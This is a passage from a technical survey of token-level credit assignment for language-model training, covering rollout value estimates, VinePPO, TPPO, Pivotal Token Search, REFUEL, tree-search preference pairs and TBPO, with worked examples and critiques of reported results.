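The same equation applies to $V^*(s')$, and so on until the end of the response, where the soft value is zero. The exponentials multiply, so their exponents add up to the total remaining reward $R$:

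$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \,\big|\, s\big].$$

The estimate is therefore

$$\hat V^*(s) = \beta \log \Big(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{R_k/\beta}\Big),$$

with all $K$ completions drawn from the reference policy. After *a* in the example, the exponentiated returns are 4 and 1 with equal probability. Their mean is 2.5, and ln 2.5 is 0.916. In the version where *ab* has a return of −ln 8, the same formula gives 0.724 after *a* and 0.405 after *b*. Reference rollouts can thus rank the first tokens correctly, even though their plain averages rank them the wrong way round, because exponentiating gives more weight to the best completions.

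However, the estimate is too low on average in small samples. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average logarithm of a noisy mean is below the logarithm of the true mean. After *a*, the expected estimate is 0.693 with one rollout, 0.805 with two and 0.865 with four. With a single rollout, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the formula returns the ordinary reference value. For large $K$, the bias is approximately

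$$-\frac{\beta}{2K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{R/\beta})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}]^2}.$$

The bias is larger for prefixes whose exponentiated returns vary more relative to their mean, so it does not cancel in comparisons between prefixes. It can make a prefix with more variable returns look worse than a less variable one with the same soft value.

A small $\beta$ makes rollout estimates much less accurate. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time from some prefix, and $\beta = 0.1$. The soft value is 0.540. Ten rollouts contain no success 90% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and a single success gives 0.770. No sample of ten can give an estimate near the true value. As $\beta$ shrinks further, the estimate approaches 1 if any rollout succeeds and stays at 0 if none does.

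A trained policy can reduce this variance. For every completion $y$ of a prefix, the DPO derivation implies

$$V^*(s) = R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}.$$

With the optimal policy, one completion would therefore give the soft value exactly. After *a* in the example, completing with *a* gives 1.386 − 0.470 and completing with *b* gives 0 + 0.916, and both equal 0.916. With a partly trained policy $\pi$ instead, the average over its completions is $V^*(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where the divergence is taken over completions of $s$. This estimate is still too low, but it involves no exponentials and becomes more accurate as the policy improves.

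### Sampling error and cost

With pass/fail rewards, the value of a prefix is the probability $p$ that a completion succeeds. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical size of its random error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

With nine rollouts, the standard error is 0.17 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.07 at $p = 0.95$, so values near 0 or 1 are easier to estimate.

An estimated advantage is the difference between two value estimates, so it contains the errors of both. With $K$ rollouts at each prefix, its standard error is about $\sqrt{0.5/K}$ near $p = 0.5$. A gap of 0.2 equals two standard errors when $K$ is 50. The required $K$ grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.05 needs 800. Detecting either gap reliably takes more rollouts than this, because when the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap falls below that threshold about half the time.

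The computation needed depends on the length of the response and the number of restart points. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and $m$ evenly spaced restart points, and each completion is about as long as the part it replaces. The average completion then has about $T/2$ tokens, so scoring one response requires generating about $KmT/2$ tokens. Zhang gives typical response lengths of about 500 tokens for school-level maths problems and 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME 2025, a maths competition.

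| Response length | Restart points | Rollouts per point | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 9 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 500 | Every token | 50 | 6.25 million |
| 23,000 | 100 | 9 | 10.4 million |
| 23,000 | 100 | 50 | 57.5 million |
| 23,000 | Every token | 50 | 13.2 billion |

Kazemnejad and colleagues generated up to 30,000 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors. At that speed, the rollouts in the last two rows would take about 32 minutes and five days, respectively, for a single response. Developers therefore estimate values only at the boundaries between reasoning steps and use few rollouts at each.

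Few rollouts can be enough for training, because training does not require a reliable estimate of each step's advantage. The expected policy-gradient update is correct for any number of rollouts $K$, and errors in individual advantages partly cancel over thousands of steps. More rollouts are needed to judge whether a particular sentence was a mistake, and fifty per prefix is a reasonable target.

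### VinePPO

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, removes PPO's value network and instead estimates the value at each step boundary from nine rollouts of the current policy. The policy never trains directly on these rollouts. All tokens in a step share one advantage. The name refers to a 2015 algorithm that also sampled from intermediate states. That algorithm required an environment that could be restarted from such a state, which is rare outside text and board games.

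The team trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, two models specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each method trained on 64 responses per question in total. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and a variant of DPO, and its lead was larger on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it did not improve only by fitting the training problems more closely.

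The extra rollouts made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy. The timings are for MATH.

| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold |

The time saved agrees with the step times for the larger model, but the average step times for the smaller one imply only a 1.9-fold saving, so the reported 3.0-fold saving may be optimistic. VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory that the value network for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up during training.

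These timings do not show that VinePPO is faster than GRPO, which uses no value network or extra rollouts. GRPO's group average is also a rollout estimate, but only of the prompt's value. The budget of 64 responses per question also excludes VinePPO's extra rollouts, so VinePPO generated far more text than GRPO.

Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved RhoMath's accuracy each time, and training converged in fewer hours even though each training step was slower. The error formula helps explain this. In the team's tuning, PPO worked best when it computed each advantage as the final outcome minus the estimated value. If a step in the response leaves the success probability at 0.5, that advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 at random even with a perfect value network, so its standard deviation is 0.5. For the same step, the difference between two rollout estimates has a standard deviation of 0.71 with one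 rollout each, 0.41 with three and 0.24 with nine.

That calculation also shows that PPO and VinePPO differ in more than how they estimate values. By Kazemnejad and colleagues' formulas, PPO's advantage includes the randomness of everything later in the response, while VinePPO's covers a single step. They say that the methods differ only in value estimation, and conclude that any gap must come from better credit assignment. Training with the final outcome minus a rollout value as the advantage would show how much of the improvement comes from accurate values and how much from the different formula.

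### How accurate learned value networks are

The main alternative to rollouts is PPO's value network, which needs only one pass per prefix. To test its accuracy, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the value at each reasoning step from 256 rollouts, treated that as the true value, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.05 of it. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training, while VinePPO's rollout-based estimates were correct 70–90% of the time.

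Nine rollouts are surprisingly accurate here, given their standard error of 0.17 at $p = 0.5$. Their estimate can never count as correct by this measure at $p = 0.5$, because the nearest possible values, 4/9 and 5/9, are both more than 0.05 away. The high accuracy must come mostly from prefixes with values close to 0 or 1, where all nine rollouts usually agree. This fits another of the team's findings, that most steps barely change the chance of success.

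The value network did worse at comparing alternatives. The team sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Yet the network explained 70–90% of the variance in the true values, which would normally indicate a well-trained network. Both results are possible if the network mainly learns how hard each problem is. That explains much of the variance between prefixes, but doesn't help to choose between two continuations of the same prefix.

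The network's errors also grew towards the end of a response, while those of rollout estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble those in the training data, so the network can rely on memory, whereas later steps are more varied. Later steps are easier to evaluate by rollouts because less remains to be decided.

A better network might close the gap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found a similar weakness in PPO's value network. It correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. When one response contained the false statement that an equation had only one solution, the rollout value fell by 0.992, but the network predicted a rise of 0.036.

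Their remedy changes how the network represents values. With pass/fail rewards, each token is evidence about whether the response will succeed. Bayes' rule gives the update in terms of odds:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

Suppose a prefix has a 50% chance of success, and the next token appears in 60% of the successful completions and 20% of the failed ones. That token triples the odds of success from 1 to 3, raising the value from 50% to 75%. These updates add when the odds are expressed as logarithms, so TPPO's network outputs one number per position, sums these numbers from the start of the response, and converts the total into a probability. The network learns from the final outcomes alone, without extra rollouts.

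This changes what the network learns easily but not what it can represent, since any sequence of values can be written as a running total of its changes. Among several networks trained on responses from the same frozen policy, TPPO's predicted the direction of change correctly more often than a standard network trained with the same loss (52.7% against 50.7%), but was still wrong nearly half the time. Counting only the changes that rollouts could measure clearly, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%.

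The policies improved much more than the value estimates did. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, with eight sampled responses per prompt during training.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

The way the advantage was calculated may explain the contrast. In these runs, it was again the final outcome minus the estimated value, so the general level of the estimate mattered more than small changes between neighbouring tokens. TPPO's estimates were also closer to the rollout values at every position tested. Better baselines could therefore explain much of the improvement, even if the network still can't identify which step went wrong.

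Wang and colleagues compared TPPO with PPO, GRPO and two other methods, but not with VinePPO, so it remains unclear whether improving the value network is a better use of compute than running rollouts. Rollouts do require a lot of compute. In their evaluation, Wang and colleagues generated 5.9 million completions to check the two value networks at nine points in each of about 5,100 responses.

### Using rollouts to label reasoning steps

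Rollouts can also supply training labels for a process reward model, which then rates new steps without further sampling. Early process reward models learned from human ratings of each step, which are expensive to collect. Math-Shepherd (2024) was one of the first methods to replace these ratings with labels from rollouts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later team found rollout labels are often worse than human ones. That team proposed filtering the rollout labels by whether they agree with a second source.

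Sampling error causes some of the wrong labels. Suppose a step is labelled good if at least one of eight rollouts from it reaches the right answer. If the step is correct but the rest of the problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 10% of the time, the step is labelled bad with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, the chance that all eight rollouts fail. More rollouts make this error rarer but make the opposite error more common. If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it in 10% of rollouts, the step is labelled good 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 97% of the time with thirty-two.

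A rollout value measures the model's chance of finishing successfully, whereas a human rater judges whether the step is correct. The value also depends on the step's position in the solution. *MARGE* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reuses rollouts from every step as training data and preference pairs, restarted Qwen2-7B-Instruct from different points in its own solutions. On average, the model succeeded more often from later points in a correct solution and less often from later points in an incorrect one. A sound first step can therefore have a much lower value than a sound last step, because more can still go wrong after it. Using the change in value from one step to the next removes some of this effect, but adds the sampling error of a second estimate.

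### Letting another model finish the response

A model other than the one in training can generate the completions. If the model in training almost never solves a problem, nearly all its rollouts fail after good and bad steps alike. If it succeeds 4% of the time after a sound step and 1% after a flawed one, separating the two rates by two standard errors takes about 215 rollouts per step. A more capable model that succeeds 90% and 30% of the time would need about four. But a model that recovers from any mistake would be as uninformative as one that always fails.

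A weaker model can also be useful if it is fast enough. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to play the puzzle games 2048 and Sokoban. The model took 3 to 6 seconds to think through a single move, so *ProAct* estimated the value of a position by finishing the game with random moves, which produced more than 1,000 completed games of 2048 in under 3 seconds. These estimates have little sampling error, but they describe how well a random player would do.

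Random rollouts still helped in many cases. Adding them to PPO raised the model's score on a version of 2048 with different tiles from 1,913 to 2,229 when the model had not first been fine-tuned on search results. When training started from a fine-tuned model, adding them lowered the score from 6,249 to 5,818. Random play may be a useful guide only for weaker players, although other differences between the two settings could also explain these results.

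The best number of rollouts differed between the two games. In 2048, ten rollouts per position did worse than none, and 100 or 1,000 did better. In Sokoban, ten did better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that random play rarely solves a Sokoban level, so averaging over many games dilutes the few successes. But averaging does not change the expected difference between two moves, and the training method rescales the differences anyway. Another possibility is that more rollouts made the model follow the move rankings from random play more closely, including the bad ones.

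Random completions would not work for text because random tokens almost never form a correct answer, so nearly every prefix would have a value of zero. A small language model is a more plausible substitute. It would reduce the compute needed to evaluate long responses, but it would undervalue any approach that it cannot carry out.

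## Comparing continuations of a shared prefix

Rollouts restart generation from a prefix to estimate its value, and the same method can produce the pairs that preference optimisation needs. A developer stops a response partway, has a model continue it in two ways, and records which continuation turns out better. The two responses are identical up to the branch, so the preference cannot be due to the text they share.

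### Shared text cancels in the loss

Let $s$ be the shared prefix, including the prompt, and let $v_w$ and $v_l$ be the preferred and dispreferred continuations. Every token before the branch has the same prefix and the same probability in both responses, so its log-ratio appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The quantity inside DPO's logistic function becomes

$$u = \beta \log \frac{\pi(v_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(v_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v_l \mid s)}.$$

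This is the ordinary DPO loss with $s$ as the prompt. The derivation from token rewards still holds, except that the soft value $V^*(s)$ cancels instead of $V^*(x)$. In the two-token example, *aa* and *ab* share an implied reward of 0.223 on the first token. Without that reward, their scores are 0.470 and −0.916, which still differ by ln 4, the difference between their returns.

The cancellation depends on how the loss combines token rewards. Discounting preserves it because shared tokens occupy the same positions in both responses, but averaging breaks it when the responses differ in length. If two responses of 100 and 150 tokens share text with a total log-probability of −45, that text contributes −0.45 to the shorter response's SimPO score and −0.30 to the longer one's, before multiplying by $\beta$. When people prefer the longer response, training can therefore reduce the SimPO loss by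 making the shared text less probable.

Even with a plain sum, the terms for two sequences cancel exactly only before the first differing token. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, train on pairs of whole reasoning chains and expect the update to fall precisely where the chains differ. But after the chains diverge, even a sentence that appears word for word in both has a different prefix in each, so its terms generally do not cancel.

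A shared prefix also saves computation. In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) process the prompt once for both responses, which made DPO training 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. Assuming running time is proportional to the number of tokens, they give the ideal speed-up as $2(p+c)/(p+2c)$ for a prefix of $p$ tokens and two continuations of $c$ tokens each. This is close to 2 for single-token continuations of a long prefix.

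### What a pair of single tokens measures

Suppose the continuations are the single tokens $a$ and $b$, and $a$ wins with probability $\sigma\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\big)$. A policy that fits these preferences satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b).$$

The pair therefore measures a difference in action value. The value of the prefix has dropped out, but the difference still depends on who finishes the response. At the prompt of the two-token example, four choices give four answers:

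| How the response continues | $Q(a) - Q(b)$ | Fitted probability of *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.347 | 0.586 |
| Optimal policy, minus its KL penalty (soft value) | 0.511 | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy, reward only | 0.647 | 0.656 |
| Best possible completion | 0.693 | 0.667 |

Only the soft value leads to the optimal policy. Averages of reference rollouts lead to the one-step policy that TDPO also learns.

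If the label records only which token did better, all four rows give the same label here, but they would not in the earlier variant of the example, where *ab* returns −ln 8. In that variant, reference rollouts favour *b* but the soft value favours *a*. A fixed label also discards the size of the difference, so the final probability of *a* depends on how long training runs.

A method that needs fewer rollouts is to complete each token once and have people compare the two finished responses. With reference rollouts, *a* wins 57.5% of the time, whereas $\sigma(0.347)$ is 58.6%. Averaging a logistic function's outputs gives a different result from applying the function to the average input, so a DPO loss on these labels slightly underestimates the difference in $Q$, however many pairs are used.

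### Pivotal Token Search

Microsoft used single-token pairs to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) call a token pivotal if it sharply changes the chance that the final answer will be correct. They illustrate this with GPT-4o's solution to a competition maths problem, sampling 529 completions after every token. The chance of success was 0.31 at the start. The word "negative" made success likely, but a later "(a)" put it at risk again.

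If this solution were the preferred response in a pair, ordinary DPO would raise the probability of both tokens and push harder on the harmful one, "(a)". The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit (the network's raw score for that token) is one minus its probability. GPT-4o assigned probabilities of 0.31 to "negative" and 0.12 to "(a)", so the gradients are 0.69 and 0.88.

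Pivotal Token Search finds such tokens and trains on each one separately:

1. Take a question with a known answer and estimate how often the model gets it right. Keep the question only if the success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard questions.
2. Take a full response and estimate the probability of success at its start and end, by sampling completions and checking their answers.
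3. If the probability changes by less than a threshold $p_{\text{gap}}$ between two points, leave that segment alone. Otherwise split it, estimate the probability at the split, and repeat the test on each half.
4. When a segment has shrunk to one token and the change is still large, keep that token as pivotal.
5. Use the question and the text before the pivotal token as the prompt. The accepted completion is one token that raises the probability of success, and the rejected completion is one token that lowers it. Both can come from completions already sampled at that prefix.

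Abdin and colleagues do not give a value for $p_{\text{gap}}$, but their illustration marks changes of at least 0.2.

Splitting takes far fewer samples than checking every position. If a 512-token response has one pivotal token and little change elsewhere, repeated halving finds the token with 11 probability estimates instead of 513. However, the search can miss tokens whose effects offset each other. If "negative" had raised the probability by exactly as much as "(a)" lowered it, a segment containing both would show no change, and the search would not split it further. Abdin and colleagues note that the search finds every pivotal token only if the probability moves almost entirely in one direction.

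The claim that the method finds only pivotal tokens assumes that its success-rate estimates are accurate. With ten completions per prefix, the estimates before and after a token differ by at least 0.2 about half the time, even when the true success rate is 0.5 in both places.

Many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one algebra problem, cross-multiplying and multiplying by each denominator in turn were both valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The resulting pair trains the model to use the method it handles better, so another model might need the opposite label.

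The search supplied most of about 250,000 pairs for a first round of DPO, just over half of them from multiple-choice questions. A second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole responses labelled by GPT-4o. The team also tested each round separately:

| Benchmark | No DPO | Pivotal tokens only | Whole responses only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
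| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The pivotal-token round accounts for nearly all the improvement on MATH, and the two rounds complement each other on GPQA and Arena-Hard. But the rounds also used different questions and different sources of labels. The pivotal-token round checked answers against the ground truth, while the second round used GPT-4o as a judge. The comparison lacks a control that runs DPO on whole correct and incorrect responses to the first round's questions, so the gain on MATH could come from reliable labels rather than from isolating single tokens.

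### REFUEL

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies shared prefixes to conversations. Its method, REFUEL, treats each reply as one action. The current policy $\pi_t$ holds a conversation with a simulated user, and REFUEL then returns to a random turn and samples a second reply. Both versions continue to the end, and a reward model scores only the finished conversations.

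At every turn, REFUEL looks for the policy that maximises expected $Q^{\pi_t}$ minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$, so $1/\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$. The solution is proportional to $\pi_t e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}}$, with a normaliser that depends only on the prefix. Comparing two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same prefix $s$ removes the normaliser. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the finished conversations, the loss is

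$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right) - (R - R')\right]^2.$$

Only the two replies at the branch enter the log-ratios. The later turns serve to estimate what those replies were worth.

Squared error suits this purpose because the prediction that minimises it is the average of the target. The average of $R - R'$ is exactly the difference in $Q$, so REFUEL avoids the small bias that single rollouts cause in a logistic loss. Unlike DPO, it also handles unpredictable user replies, because their randomness only adds noise that averages out over many conversations.

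The penalty applies to each round's change, so the policy can drift over several rounds. In the two-token example, with $\eta = 1$ and each token treated as a turn, the probability that the first token is *a* is 0.586 after one round and 0.730 after two. With a penalty tied to the original reference policy, the optimum is 0.625. Gao and colleagues ran only two rounds in their main experiment.

That experiment trained Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original model on 500 test prompts. REFUEL takes its squared-error update from REBEL, an earlier method for single replies, so comparing it with variants of REBEL shows what each of REFUEL's changes contributes. The figures are average win rates over the five turns.

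| Source of the prefixes | Train only the last reply | Train a reply at any turn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | 54.2 | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Each change adds about 2.5 points. The standard error of a single turn's win rate is about 2.2 points, so the combined gain of 5.1 is better supported than either change alone. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion-parameter model on the fourth and fifth turns, 57.2 to 53.0 and 58.6 to 55.4, but scored lower on the first, 55.2 to 70.4. Training and testing used the same simulated user, so some of the advantage in later turns may not carry over to human users.

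### Preference pairs from tree search

Tree search explores several continuations at each step of a solution and spends more effort on the promising ones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal et al., 2024) uses it to collect pairs of reasoning steps. The search favours steps with a high estimated $Q$, to which it adds a bonus for steps that are probable under the policy but have rarely been visited. It continues to a complete answer, then updates the $Q$ estimates along the path back to the start. At each depth, the steps with the highest and lowest $Q$ after a common prefix form a preference pair.

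A state's score combines the correctness of the answer (1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if unfinished) with the model's confidence that the reasoning is right. A step's reward is the change in this score. Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the score at the prefix, so the intermediate confidence ratings cancel. These ratings act as a potential function, and sibling steps differ only in the outcomes they lead to.

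The search estimates a different $Q$ from plain rollouts because it averages over its own visits. In the two-token example, if it visits *aa* three times as often as *ab*, its estimate for the prefix *a* is 1.040, compared with 0.693 under the reference policy. More searching moves the estimate towards the value of the best completion.

The training loss allows for wrong labels. If the search visited the preferred step $N_w$ times and the other step $N_l$ times, the loss is

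$$-(1-\alpha)\log \sigma(u) - \alpha \log \sigma(-u), \qquad \alpha = \frac{N_l}{N_w + N_l}.$$

The loss is smallest at $u = \log(N_w/N_l)$, where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visit counts of the preferred and rejected steps, so the policy learns the ratio of visits rather than the difference in $Q$. If the preferred step has 30 visits and the rejected step has 10, the policy learns a 75% preference for the preferred step. If the rejected step, which has the lower $Q$, has more visits, the loss trains the policy to favour it despite its label.

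Xie and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and controlled the number of samples so that whole-response pairs had a comparable compute budget. The table shows accuracy on two maths datasets and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Whole-response pairs, current policy | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
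| Step pairs, initial policy | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Step pairs, current policy | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Same, with reference solutions | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – |

Step pairs made little difference in mathematics unless the search also had the reference solutions, which raised the accuracy of the training labels from 81.2% to 97.9%. Step pairs gained most over whole-response pairs on CommonsenseQA, but a model trained to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning, scored higher there, at 79.3%.

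VinePPO and MARGE, described earlier, later used such restarts for other purposes. A 2026 method uses no rollouts and tries to learn preferences between tokens from pairs of whole responses alone.

### TokenRatio

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, propose token-level Bregman preference optimisation, or TBPO. It assumes that a Bradley–Terry model describes the choice between the two responses' next tokens at every position $t$:

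$$P(y_{w,t} \succ y_{l,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_{w,t}) - S(s_t^l, y_{l,t})\big).$$

After the responses diverge, the prefixes $s_t^w$ and $s_t^l$ differ, and terms that depend only on the prefix no longer cancel. TBPO therefore adds a baseline $b(s)$ to each log-ratio, and the difference in scores becomes

$$m_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_t^l)} + \beta\big[b(s_t^w) - b(s_t^l)\big].$$

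The TBPO-Q variant uses the reference policy's action value as its score, so $b(s)$ is the logarithm of the normaliser $Z(s)$ from TDPO's derivation. A small network attached to the language model's last layer learns to predict $b(s)$, without sending gradients into the language model. The TBPO-A variant uses the reference policy's advantage instead, so $b(s)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ at the prefix $s$, as in TDPO. To estimate this divergence, TBPO-A samples a token from the reference policy and computes $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the token's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

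Write $R_t = e^{-m_t}$ for the predicted odds against the preferred token. The loss compares predicted with true odds by a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function $h$ lies above its tangent line. In a form that needs only the labels, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TBPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(h'(R_t)R_t - h(R_t) - h'(1/R_t)\Big)\right],$$

where $T$ is the length of the shorter response. At the settings that Nguyen and colleagues used, each term reduces to $(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1)/4$. If people prefer one token with probability $p$, the average of this loss is lowest when $m_t = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as with the logistic loss.

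The data contain one verdict per pair, whereas the model needs one per position. Nguyen and colleagues bridge the gap by assuming that preferences between partial responses multiply:

$$P(y_{w,\le t} \succ y_{l,\le t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(y_{w,i} \succ y_{l,i}).$$

If the probability that a response wins is the product of its token-level win probabilities, it wins only by winning at every token, so the overall result determines the result at each position. Real comparisons cannot work this way, because two equally good responses of 100 tokens would each win with probability $2^{-100}$, although one of them has to win. In the two-token example, *aa* beats *ba* with probability 0.586 at both positions under TBPO-A's score. The product is 0.343, and the product for the opposite result is 0.172, which leaves almost half the probability unassigned. Rescaling the two products to add up to one gives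 the correct 2/3. But the rescaled model is $\sigma(\sum_t m_t)$, which depends only on the sum, so the comparison again does not determine the individual terms.

The loss used by Nguyen and colleagues has only the response's label to use at every token, although they say that they do not merely copy it. At position $t$, the network can learn how often a response wins given both partial responses so far, averaged over the ways the dataset continues them. Each response serves as one rollout from each of its own prefixes. If the reference policy wrote the responses in the two-token example, those starting with *a* would beat those starting with *b* 57.5% of the time, close to the 58.6% that TBPO-Q's score implies. This works only when many responses share a prefix. Otherwise the network has to generalise from other prompts, as it does in DPO.

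Even with perfect data, the policy that TBPO aims for is TDPO's one-step policy, not the optimal one.

The results are still good. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, along with training time on the same hardware.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 | 1 h 52 min |
| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 | 2 h 29 min |
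| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 | 5 h 40 min |
| TBPO with no baseline | – | 68.4 | – |
| TBPO-Q | 61.0 | 70.4 | 2 h 52 min |
| TBPO-A | 60.7 | 70.5 | 2 h 38 min |

On Llama 3, the token-level loss alone gained about two points over DPO, and the baseline added another two. A loss from the same Bregman family, applied to whole responses, scored only 65.7, so the shape of the loss does not seem to explain the gain.

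Length might explain TBPO's improvement. TBPO stops at the end of the shorter response, so it ignores the extra tokens in the longer one. POET makes the same cut before ordinary DPO training, and most of its improvement came from equalising the lengths. TBPO's answers on Anthropic's HH prompts were also shorter than those of the other methods, which fits this explanation. The obvious control would be DPO trained on truncated pairs.

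The loss also does little to distinguish between tokens. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred token has doubled in probability and the dispreferred one has halved. Ignoring the baseline, $m_t$ is 0.139, and the next update is only 6% weaker than at the start of training. Any improvement in credit assignment must come mainly from the baseline or from how the network generalises.

### Earlier errors, old prefixes and missing checkers

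Shared-prefix pairs cannot correct a mistake made before the branch, because both responses share it and its terms cancel. If the two-token dataset contained only *aa* against *ab* and *ba* against *bb*, DPO could learn the right second token after each prefix but would get no information about the first. The probability of *aa* would be 0.4 instead of the optimal 0.5. Branching in many places remedies this. Tree search forms a pair at every depth, REFUEL picks turns at random, and Pivotal Token Search branches wherever it detects a change. But Pivotal Token Search skips questions that the model answers correctly less than 20% of the time, so the model learns nothing from its early mistakes on them.

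A more persistent problem is that the policy, as it changes, reaches prefixes that the stored pairs do not cover. Xie and colleagues prove that training on pairs from a fixed sampling policy can fail when that policy rarely produces a bad response that the current policy favours, because no pair then lowers that response's probability. In their experiments, fresh pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points on ARC-Challenge but by less than one point on GSM8K and MATH. They attribute the small gain in maths to the initial model already being well trained on similar problems.

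REFUEL's tests also support this. When the users' questions came from a fixed list, training at any turn on the dataset's prefixes gave a win rate of 34.4% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning conversations, compared with REFUEL's 79.6%. But training only the last reply on the dataset's prefixes still reached 70.4%, so using those prefixes cannot fully explain the gap.

Labels also go out of date as the policy changes. In the version of the two-token example where *ab* returns −ln 8, reference rollouts favour *b*, but *a* becomes the correct label once the policy has learned to follow it with another *a*. Pairs collected only before training would keep teaching the model to avoid *a*.

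The main limitation of these methods is that they need a checker. Abdin and colleagues used Pivotal Token Search only on tasks with ground truth, such as mathematics, question answering and code. The model's own judgement is a poor substitute. When Xie and colleagues removed the example answer from the self-evaluation prompt, the model's ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones on MATH fell from 76.6% to 48.1%, where chance is 50%.

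A reward model can score open-ended text, as in REFUEL. If it overrates a topic and adds the same amount to both continuations' scores, that error cancels when the scores are subtracted, as does the shared prefix's contribution, but a bias towards long or flattering continuations remains. People could compare the continuations instead, given clear instructions on what to judge.

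## When token-level estimates improve on one reward per response

Scoring partial responses by rollouts takes far more computation than scoring each finished response once, and training may not need it, because a single reward for the whole response already gives the correct update on average. Researchers disagree about how many responses it takes for the average update to get close to the correct one, and about what happens when a developer can't sample new responses.

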